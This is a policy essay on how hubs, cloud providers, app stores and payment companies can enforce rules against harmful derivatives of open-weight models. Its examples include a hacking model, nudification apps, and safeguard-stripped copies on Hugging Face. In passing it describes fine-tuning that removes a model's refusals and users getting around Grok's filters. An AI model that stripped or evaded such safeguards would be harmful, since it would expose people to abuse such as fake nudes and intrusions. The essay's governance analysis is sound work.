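Suppose a three-person security firm fine-tunes an open-weight model to find and exploit flaws in websites, and publishes it as Sorrel on a large hub that uses the rule proposed earlier. Companies use Sorrel to test their own sites, but criminals could use it to attack other people's. It has 2,400 downloads and a demo.

On 2 March a web-hosting company complains that an intruder used Sorrel against one of its customers, and attaches a log. The reviewer finds that the model's page describes "security testing" but also shows Sorrel copying the customer list of a working online shop, with no mention of the shop's permission. On 3 March she switches off the demo and puts the files on a seven-day hold. She sends the firm her reasons and asks for an answer within five days.

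The firm replies on 5 March that the shop had hired it, but says the contract is confidential. The reviewer considers the claim plausible but unproven. On 9 March she removes the files and sends this statement:

> We removed Sorrel's files from our hub today, 9 March, in all countries and with no end date. The demo, which we switched off on 3 March, will stay off. You can still use your account and your other models. We began this review after a complaint on 2 March, which included a log that appears to show an intruder using Sorrel. We removed the model because the third example on your page shows it entering a working online shop and copying its customer list. The log was not a reason for the removal, since one attack does not show how most people use the model. You told us on 5 March that the shop had hired you, but you did not send evidence. Paragraph 1(c) of our model rule forbids models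 that someone has designed, modified or promoted for entering computer systems without their owners' permission. Your page uses the shop example to promote Sorrel and does not mention permission. A person made this decision, and we used no automated tools to find or assess the model. You can appeal for free until 9 September by replying to this message. A reviewer who has not worked on this case will answer within seven days. A letter from the shop's owner would help, and you may black out confidential details. We will keep your files, page and discussions until the appeal period and any appeal are over. If you are in the European Union, you can also take the dispute to a certified outside body at little or no cost. You may also go to court.

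The statement leaves out the hosting company's name, which the firm does not need for its defence, and specifies what evidence is missing. If the firm had been told only that "your repository violated our content policy", it might have argued at length for the value of security research. Outsiders have roughly as little information about why Hugging Face removed the stripped version of GLM-5.3, because it gave no public explanation.

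On 14 March the firm appeals, with a letter from the shop's owner and a contract dated before the test. A second reviewer, who has worked in security testing, confirms the letter with the shop. On 18 March he restores the files and asks the firm to state on the page that the owner had agreed to the test. He keeps the demo off until the firm limits it to a practice website, because anonymous visitors could otherwise use it to attack real sites from the hub's machines. He sends the firm a separate statement of reasons for that restriction.

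The hub tells the hosting company about both decisions. Paragraph 4 of the rule requires reliable evidence that people use a model mainly for a forbidden purpose, and one log is not enough. The hosting company may still reasonably think the second reviewer was too lenient, because its customer was attacked. If so, it can also take the dispute to an outside body.

The first reviewer was right to question the shop example, but she probably should not have blocked the files. The intruder already had a copy, and the block kept out new users with lawful work for 15 days. Switching off the demo and gating the files would have let defenders keep working while the firm found its evidence. The hub must include the reversal in its yearly report under Article 15. If many of its reversals involve security models, someone with security experience should make the first decision.

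## What cloud and chip-rental companies can enforce

People who have already downloaded a model may still have to rent a computer to run it, as the maker of the photo editor built on Larch's derivative does. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known plan for using computing companies as enforcers. They designed it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which developers train on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Altering an open model takes so much less computing that only parts of the plan still work.

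### Four roles for a computing company

Governments already require banks and airlines to identify customers, keep records and turn some people away. Heim and colleagues want computing companies to do something similar, in four roles:

- A securer protects customers' models and data from theft.
- A record keeper stores information about who used its machines and how much.
- A verifier checks who the customer is, and whether the machines' activity matches what the customer said about the job.
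- An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

The companies already collect much of the necessary data. They bill by the number of chips and hours, and they monitor power use and network traffic to keep the machines healthy. These measurements can help distinguish training a large model from running one. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software used such data to tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that real customers' workloads are more varied than those in the experiments, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting someone to a regulator.

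Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, described the identity check in more detail. Their scheme would start at a threshold number of operations (single multiplications or additions). They suggested setting it near the number used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A provider would verify the registration, directors and ultimate owners of any company above the threshold and ask what the computing was for. It could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold so that no customer crossed it unnoticed.

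Egan and Heim left smaller jobs out on purpose. They acknowledged that some less advanced models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but argued that covering every model "would capture too much information to be useful". They expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it. Almost all people who make derivatives are far below it, so the scheme would not cover them.

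### How little computing a derivative takes

A common rule of thumb estimates the computing needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 800 books. The job takes

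6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 29 hours. The modifier would probably spread the work over several chips, since one may not have enough memory, but the total would still be about 29 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $90. Training an adapter takes about a third less computing because the base model's weights do not change, and merging two models requires no training.

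Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 leading chips for 90 days, which implies a slower pace of about 2 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that pace, the fine-tuning job would take one chip a little over two days, which is still trivial.

The EU's AI Act places documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who changes a model enough becomes a provider too. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the rule of thumb reduces this to a comparison of tokens. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to use more than 5 trillion to count as a provider, and this one used 100 million.

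A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| EU fixed threshold for modifying most general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 800 |
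| A third of the original training in this example | 2.1 × 10^24 | 50,000 |
| EU fixed threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 79,000 |
| EU presumption that a new model poses systemic risk | 10^25 | About 240,000 |
| Reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked | 10^26 | About 2.4 million |

Egan and Heim worry that AI developers would split up training runs the way bank customers have sometimes split up deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. But someone making a derivative of an open-weight model would have nothing to gain from splitting up the training.

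A threshold low enough to catch the 70-billion-parameter job would apply to anyone who rents one chip for a little over a day, including students and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters. If a thorough check of a company and its owners cost $500, it would be negligible next to a $50 million training run but more than five times the price of the 70-billion-parameter job.

The amount of computing is also a poor guide to harm. The hospital's derivative could easily need more than the adapter that undresses people in photos. If the photo editor needs ten seconds of chip time per picture, one rented chip can produce 8,640 pictures a day.

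### What remains of the four roles

A cloud company's role as securer mostly disappears with open-weight models, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. The company should still protect the photographs and training data its customers store.

Of the roles cloud companies could play, record keeping remains the most workable for open-weight models. Heim and colleagues value it partly because records help investigators identify who was responsible for an incident. If a woman discovers a fake nude of herself and the police trace it to the photo editor's server, the cloud company can tell them, under a court order, who was paying for the server. The company doesn't need to know what software was on it, and the records are equally useful whether the customer rented one chip or 10,000.

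A company can check the identities of both large and small customers, though perhaps small ones less thoroughly. Classifying what a customer is running is much less useful, because even a perfect classifier would show only that the customer was fine-tuning a language model or running an image editor, as thousands of others do. Heim and colleagues say a company cannot currently check finer details, such as the training data, without access to the customer's code or data.

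For enforcement, Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible and blocking a particular model as currently impossible without that same access. The second rating conflicts with some of their own examples of enforcement, such as refusing to run a model that breaks the rules. A company that rents out bare machines could do that only if somebody else told it which machine the model was on. It could then stop that machine, reduce its computing power or close the customer's account, as AWS did with Parler's.

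### Three kinds of cloud service

These limits apply mainly to companies that rent out machines and leave the software to the customer. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models, and those services can do much more about a derivative. In managed fine-tuning, a third kind of service, the customer supplies the training examples and the provider trains the model on its own machines.

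| Service | What the provider handles | What it can check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | The model, requests and outputs | A model before running it; requests and outputs afterwards | Refuse a model, an adapter or one request |
| Managed fine-tuning | The original model, the training examples and the finished derivative | The examples before training; the derivative afterwards | Refuse the job or withhold the derivative |
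| Bare machine rental | The customer's details and payments; chips, hours, power use and traffic volume | The customer's identity; roughly what kind of job is running | Slow or stop a machine, or close the account |

A managed fine-tuning company is unusually well placed because it can act before a harmful derivative exists. If a customer sends it pairs of pictures showing the same women clothed and naked, it can refuse the job. It should also test the finished derivative, because some training examples that look harmless individually can still weaken a model's refusals. It also has to decide whether customers may download it. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can switch the derivative off later, but an honest customer then can't move to a competitor without paying for the training again.

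A hosted-inference firm can check customers' models at upload and while they run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways to govern models at this stage, whether by monitoring their use, verifying facts about them or enforcing rules. It rates fifteen as ready, meaning only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari finds that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates and its users have no more than moderate skill. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed on five.

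His most useful finding about derivatives is that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. Larch's adapter removes the model's tendency to refuse, but it can't switch off a filter that a hosted-inference firm applies to every finished picture. If the app maker moves to a bare machine, he decides whether to have a filter, and he has no reason to want one.

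Ansari also points out that identity checks are harder to apply to hosted inference than to training. A frontier developer is one large customer that signs a contract for a long job. A hosted-inference firm receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, and may know the app maker but not the person who submitted a classmate's photograph. The firm could require the app maker to attach a code for each user, which would let it block one abuser without learning a name. An app maker who profits from abuse could assign the codes dishonestly, so the firm should also check how many of the app's requests it has to refuse, and treat the app itself as the problem if it refuses most of them.

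### What inspection would cost customers

A company that rents out bare machines could learn more by opening its customers' files, but Heim and colleagues call that level of access unacceptable. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data unless the customer agrees, the law compels them, or they need to keep the machines working. Microsoft kept this promise when it used its own records to investigate the Israeli military unit.

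A cloud company's promise not to look at customers' data also protects people who are not its customers. If the company searched its machines for model adapters used to undress people in photos, it would also open a hospital's discharge letters, which patients never agreed to share with it. The same search could expose an unreleased product or a journalist's sources. Customers who had a choice would move to a provider that did not search, perhaps in another country, and so would the maker of an undressing app.

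Identity records carry a smaller version of the same risk, because governments can demand whatever a company keeps. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A provider that collected passport details from every hobbyist would hold a lot of sensitive data in order to find a few offenders, most of whom would have valid passports.

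Monitoring hosted inference intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training runs does, because a log of requests can show what someone asked about their illness or marriage, while a training log may show only that a company used 500 chips in March. The provider has to process the requests anyway, so an automatic check that keeps no copy adds little intrusion. Letting employees read requests is much more intrusive, and a provider should do so only when it has a specific reason to suspect abuse.

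Confidential computing might reduce the conflict. It runs the customer's program in a sealed area of a chip that the cloud company cannot look into. The chip can also certify a chosen fact about that program without revealing the rest. The hospital, for instance, could prove that it was running the original Larch without revealing its pictures. Heim and colleagues write that nobody has yet fully validated these methods in commercial use. They would mostly help honest customers clear themselves. The app maker could decline to prove anything, and the sealed area would hide his model from the cloud company too.

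Routine searches of rented machines don't seem worth the intrusion on every customer, since an offender could evade them with encryption or by moving to another provider. A cloud company does better to keep billing and identity records and act on well-supported complaints.

### Models too large to run at home

The small cost of making a derivative does not mean that everyone can run it. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up

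10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 gigabytes

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025 in the same family as the current leader, is about that size. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill more than six chips, and each conversation needs additional working memory. A standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes and, at $3 per chip-hour, would cost about $17,000 a month to rent.

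A company or a criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not. An enthusiast can buy a workstation with enough ordinary memory to run such a model slowly for one person. Universities and large companies may own suitable servers. Most other people who want to use the largest open models or their derivatives have to rent servers.

Cloud companies therefore have more influence over harms that require large models. If Larch had 12 billion parameters, it would occupy about 6 gigabytes at 4 bits, and people could run it on a gaming computer without renting a cloud server. Image editors like Larch account for most of the abuse that researchers have measured on hubs. The models that worry security experts because they can find and exploit software flaws are often far larger, so more people would be unable to use them if cloud companies refused to run them.

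Eight chips are far fewer than the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' example, so a KYC scheme for frontier training would not cover this customer either. But the model's size does help enforcement, because few people want to pay for a whole server to ask a few questions. Many will instead buy access from a hosted-inference firm that shares the server among its customers. That firm knows which model it is running. If it refuses to host a version advertised for breaking into strangers' computers, those customers must find another host or pay for a server themselves.

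This advantage may not last, because a smaller model next year may do what a trillion-parameter model does today. Ansari lists compressing models to fit on consumer hardware as one way that capabilities are falling outside rules about training.

### From the 2024 proposal to the November 2026 rule

The United States has twice tried to make computing companies learn more about their customers. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained very large models. It would have let the government order them to restrict an account, or access from a whole country, in response to a pattern of malicious hacking.

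The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks also rested on an order against hacking from rented servers that Trump had signed in 2021, so they kept part of their legal basis, but the department is not known to have issued a final version. An advisory committee on telecommunications security had criticised universal checks as ineffective against hackers and bad for both privacy and American cloud companies' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues argued only for checks on frontier developers. Egan and Heim had earlier suggested light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. Only the light checks would matter for derivatives.

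The second attempt used export controls. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but not rentals of the same chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a data centre in another country.

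The bureau closed much of that gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and effective three days later. The bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving the chips.

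Data centres must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba have to identify their end users. Centres that already supplied significant computing to these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule could still change, since the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

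"Significant" has a precise meaning here. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about

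12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is far fewer than the 60,000 chips in the frontier example, but far more than someone modifying a model needs. If 760 chips could share the work perfectly, they would finish the 70-billion-parameter job in just over two minutes. Renting one chip for a day would not by itself take a data centre over the threshold.

### Who the customer is and what the model does

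The November rule depends almost entirely on who the customer is. A Chinese medical company that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway would need a licence even to train a model that reads X-rays. The maker of the photo editor, who lives in Leeds and rents one chip, needs no licence, no matter how many women he harms. An American company that runs a Chinese open model on American machines is also unaffected, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the model comes from.

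*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* makes clear that the rule depends on the amount of computing and the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A data centre relying on that exemption has to know what its customer is doing, and so faces the problem of finding out what is running on its machines.

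The bureau also formally abolished an export control on the weights of certain advanced models, which was in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced. The control exempted published weights, so it would not have covered Larch or its derivatives.

A cloud company can apply rules about customers more easily than rules about models. It can check a company's registration and owners when the account opens, without looking at the customer's data, and these details rarely change from day to day. To apply a rule about a model, it needs evidence of what the model does, and the customer can replace the model in minutes. But a rule based on where a company is headquartered burdens every company from a listed country, including harmless ones, and misses offenders from everywhere else. A rule against using models to undress people in pictures can cover offenders in any country, but the cloud company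 can enforce it only if someone can see the model or its pictures.

Identity checks can still help enforce a rule about models. If a cloud company closes the photo editor's account after a well-founded complaint, and new customers need only an email address and a payment card, the app maker can return the same afternoon. Checking his identity document would make that harder. He could then register a new company in a friend's name, which only a closer look at its owners and payments would reveal. The cloud company can't afford that closer look for every $90 job, but it can for a new account that shares a payment card, address or web domain with one it has just closed.

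## What app stores and payment companies can enforce

Even if the maker of the photo editor finds another cloud company, he still needs customers and a way to charge them. An app store can bring him customers, and Apple and Google usually collect subscription payments for the apps they list. If he sells through a website instead, he needs a company to process card payments.

### What an app reviewer can see

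A developer who wants to sell an app through Apple submits the app's files, description and screenshots. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, as of February 2026, the developer must also give reviewers a working account and keep the app's servers running while they test it. The app may not have hidden features, include "overtly sexual or pornographic material", or download code that changes what the app does.

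The photo editor's model runs on a server, so a reviewer can check all this without learning which model the app uses. If the app maker replaces ordinary Larch with the undressing derivative a week after approval, the app's files stay the same and Apple receives nothing new to review. Apple requires apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI, but this disclosure identifies at most the company, not the model.

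Other apps run models on the phone itself and let users choose which ones to download. Apple's ban on downloaded code probably doesn't cover model weights, because they are data that the app's existing code reads. A reviewer can test the models available during the review, but not one that a user adds later.

Google's rules address the model more directly. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent forbidden content, including sexual deepfakes, and to let users report it inside the app. In August, Aquino (2026) told developers in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* to give reviewers access to paid features and to have evidence ready that the underlying model refuses requests for explicit edits. Google says it keeps testing apps after approving them, which is the only way a store could notice that a developer had switched models.

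### Nudification apps in both stores

*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026 by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Since 38 of them were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, not the more than 100 often reported.

The investigators searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens of apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They tested only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They counted any app that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. They also counted some apps that they could not test but that advertised templates for undressing women. The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, but those figures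 cover all uses of the apps, including harmless edits.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers that their apps could be removed. Google removed 31. One developer in Poland admitted the problem and quickly released a stronger filter for Android, though he needed longer to fix the iPhone version. A warning can therefore lead a developer to improve an app while its other users keep access to it.

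The Tech Transparency Project then tested how easily people could find these apps. For *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, it tried the top ten results for seven search terms. In Apple's store, 18 of 46 apps could undress women, as could 20 of 49 in Google's. Both stores also showed ads for such apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Two apps from the January investigation no longer produced nudes but still put women in bikinis.

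In October, the Tech Transparency Project set up test accounts for a 13-year-old boy, which had access to 135 nudification apps (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, 2026). Apps that the stores removed kept working on the test phones. Removing an app from a store therefore mainly stops new downloads, much as removing a model from a hub does, and someone else has to shut down the app's server.

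The following month, researchers reported a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

Outside investigators repeatedly found apps that the stores' own reviewers had missed or approved. The investigators used different methods each time, so their counts do not show whether the problem is growing.

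### Face-swap apps without filters

Apps that don't advertise undressing can still be used for it. A face-swap app puts one person's face on another person's body, usually as a joke, but a user can supply a picture of a naked body. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested how many of these apps would refuse to make such a swap.

The researchers searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They could test only 155, because many of the others had no face-swap feature, accepted only the developer's own templates, were no longer in the store or did not work. Each test paired an AI-generated face with an AI-generated nude body. The researchers used four pairs, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman, and paid for subscriptions where necessary.

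| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some swaps | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

If the stores were alike, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's specific rule on AI content may explain the difference, since Apple had no equivalent. That is plausible, but the two searches may also have found different kinds of developers.

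None of the apps' descriptions mentioned making nudes, and an app's popularity, terms of service and privacy policy did not predict whether it had a filter. A store that reads only descriptions and policies would miss these apps, and a quick test could also mislead it. Of the 16 apps that blocked some swaps, 12 blocked the one using the light-skinned woman, so a reviewer who tried only that swap would have passed them. Half of the 16 failed only on pictures of people with dark skin.

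The study is limited because it used only one search term and left out apps that swap faces only in video. Some apps may also react differently to AI-generated pictures than to real ones. The test shows that an app lacks a working nudity filter, not that its developer wants people to make fake nudes. For a store, though, the missing filter is easier to prove and to fix.

Apple and Google should be able to afford more testing. Suppose a store has 10,000 AI image apps and a reviewer spends an hour on each. At $40 an hour, one round of testing would cost $400,000. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so they may have earned as much as $35 million from the apps in the January investigation.

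### Whether Grok got special treatment

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexual images of women and children. In a letter published on 9 January, three Democratic senators called on Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until X fixed the problem (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026). Both apps remained in the stores.

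Apple had acted privately, as it told the senators in a 30 January letter that NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both X and Grok in violation of its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected a first update because the changes did not go far enough. It then decided that X had mostly solved its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok. Apple approved a later version, though NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions.

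Critics quoted in heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* believe Apple would have been stricter with a single developer or a startup. Some evidence supports this. Apple removed 28 of the 47 apps in the January investigation soon after hearing about them, but gave Grok several chances. *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes a harsher case, in which Apple told the maker of an AI photo editor on 25 January that it might close their account. But Apple had accused this developer of repeatedly trying to evade review, which is more serious than having a weak filter, and the thread gives only the developer's side.

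*Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the stores' inaction on Grok with their quick removal of apps for reporting immigration enforcement. Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that Apple removed ICEBlock, which he considers lawful, and similar apps within hours of a demand from the Justice Department in October 2025. The removals are stronger evidence that government pressure affects enforcement than that a developer's size does.

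Apple could reasonably argue that removing X would have cut off millions of people who never made such images. That justifies giving a large app time to improve, but it does not explain the secrecy or why other apps with many harmless uses should get less time. Apple also warned some small developers before removing their apps, and nobody outside the company knows how many warnings it sends. The evidence suggests that Apple was more patient with Grok than with most apps, but does not prove that the size or influence of Grok's owner was the reason.

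In June 2026 Apple added a similar procedure to its rule on user-generated content. Under the rule, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple will ask a developer to remove offending content and provide a plan for complying. It may then remove the app until the developer shows improvement, or remove it immediately in serious cases. Small developers can now ask for the same steps that Grok received, but the rule sets no deadlines.

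The Grok dispute also shows that a model can still be used to undress people through other apps after its own app is fixed. By April, the Grok app was refusing to do so in the tests for Tech Transparency Project. The same researchers found another app that sent pictures to xAI, the company behind Grok, and returned an image of a topless woman. Its developer in Tokyo confirmed that the app used Grok, said they had not known it could produce such images, and tightened the app's settings.

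### How a card company's rule reaches a website

Apple and Google process payments as well as reviewing apps. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), he faulted the companies in the letters for continuing to process payments after almost a year of warnings and mentioned possible civil penalties. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

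A website that takes card payments usually depends on several companies. A payment processor sends each payment request to an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the website's behalf. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects that bank to the customer's bank. The network makes rules for the banks and can penalise an acquiring bank whose merchants break them. The bank then puts pressure on the processor, which puts pressure on the website, so a website may have to obey a card network that never contacts it.

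Payment companies normally see only the merchant and its transactions, so they may learn about a harmful model from complaints and news reports. They have influence because most online businesses need to accept cards.

### Civitai's rule changes in spring 2025

Civitai, a hub for image models, needs card payments to sell memberships and credits for generating pictures. In late April 2025 it announced a ban on depictions of incest and stricter rules on other sexual and violent content, including sexual pictures of real people. It linked the changes to demands from payment companies.

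Civitai lost its card payments despite the new rules. In May it told users that its processor would stop serving it on 23 May. Civitai said the processor objected to AI-generated adult content in general, even when it was legal and moderated. On 23 May, Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people. It said new payment partners required the change, and it also cited new laws. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act four days earlier.

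Civitai's old payment processor left over a broader category of content than deepfakes, and Civitai banned models of real people partly to attract a replacement. The new laws make it harder to say how much the payment companies contributed to the ban. Still, 404 Media had been reporting on the misuse of Civitai's models since 2023, and Civitai adopted the ban only when it was losing its card payments.

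The ban also covered harmless fan art, but it protected the people the models depicted. A payment company cannot control the copies that users moved to other hosts unless those hosts also need its services.

### Lawful games on Steam and itch.io

Similar pressure affected games about fictional characters in July 2025, when Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop processing payments for stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Valve, which runs Steam, the largest store for computer games, then added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. It removed many adult games, a large number of them about incest. Valve said that losing payment methods would have prevented customers from buying other games too.

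The smaller store itch.io went much further. Around 24 July it hid everything labelled as adult from its search and browsing pages, reportedly more than 20,000 works. It said it had acted too urgently to warn creators, and that it would review the content to see what its payment partners allowed. The hidden works included many free ones, which involved no card payments, and itch.io began restoring these to its search pages about a week later.

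The companies disagreed about who was responsible. On 1 August Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks but had not spoken to Valve, even though Valve had asked it to. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of selling legal games and cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand.

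Both accounts could be true. Mastercard may never have looked at a particular game, and banks may have withdrawn their support because they feared breaking a vague rule. The result is the same for a developer whose game disappeared, but there is no obvious company to hold responsible.

Larch's derivative harms the real woman in the photograph, while the games involved invented people, and many were legal to sell. Under the five-question test proposed earlier, a payment company would have had good grounds to act against an undressing service but weak grounds to make itch.io hide every adult work.

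### Stores and payment companies compared

| | App stores | Payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for ICEBlock, days for many nudification apps, weeks for Grok | Civitai got a few days' notice; itch.io gave creators none |
| Precision | One app or update; a store can also demand a fix | Usually the whole merchant, which then decides what to remove |
| Transparency | Published rules, but private warnings and decisions | Published network rules, but private demands passed along a chain |
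| Appeal | An appeal to the store, with no fixed deadline | No known appeal for creators; Valve says it could not reach Mastercard |

App stores are the better place to enforce a rule about what an app does, because reviewers can test the app and ask the developer to change it. However, Aquino warns that reviews and appeals involving generative AI may occasionally take longer. As described earlier, EU law can give a developer further rights, including the right to a statement of reasons.

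Payment companies can act just as fast, but they are poorly placed to judge individual models. A threat to withdraw card payments endangers a merchant's whole income, so the merchant has a strong incentive to remove more than necessary. A payment company would do less damage if it named the service it objected to, cited the rule and gave the merchant a short deadline to remove only that service. It could act faster against a business that sells only fake nudes.

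### Sellers, websites and hobbyists

App stores and payment companies have the most influence over people who sell something. A photo-editing app with thousands of subscribers loses money every day it is missing from the stores. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter has no subscribers, app listing or merchant account to lose.

The difference shows in how people share these tools. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from the forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. On Reddit, promoters earned commissions by sending curious users to commercial services through referral links, a trade that app stores and payment companies could disrupt. On 4chan, more experienced users disliked commercial services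 and taught newcomers to run models on their own computers. The model that 4chan users mentioned most often came up 1,049 times there and only 18 times in the Reddit data.

Many commercial services avoid the app stores by operating as websites. Apple tells developers whose apps do not suit its store that "there is always the open Internet". In the EU and Japan, developers can also distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces, and in the EU through their own websites. Apple still checks those apps and applies its ban on hidden features, but it does not list its ban on sexual material among the rules they must follow.

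A payment company can still cut off a website that accepts cards. The site could then ask for cryptocurrency, which would inconvenience many casual customers, or open a merchant account under another company's name. The second option is harder for a well-known hub like Civitai than for a small, obscure undressing site.

App stores and payment companies can't stop someone who runs a free copy of Larch's derivative at home, because there is no sale to block or app to remove. Commercial apps are easier to interrupt because most seem to depend on servers. Of the 98 tested face-swap apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it in the cloud and 17 on the phone, according to Daffalla and colleagues. When a store removes one of the 81, the app's cloud provider can also cut off customers who have already installed it.

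## Dealing with copies and moves to other hosts

Shutting down the photo editor doesn't remove other copies of Larch's derivative. The modifier's adapter may still be on one hub and a repackaged copy on another, and somebody may have saved both in case of a ban. Two studies from September 2026 measured how common such copies are. One covers models stripped of their safeguards, mostly language models, and the other image models advertised for uses that hubs restrict.

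### Safeguard-stripped models on Hugging Face

10a Labs examined Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original safeguard-stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' originals averaged 1.9.

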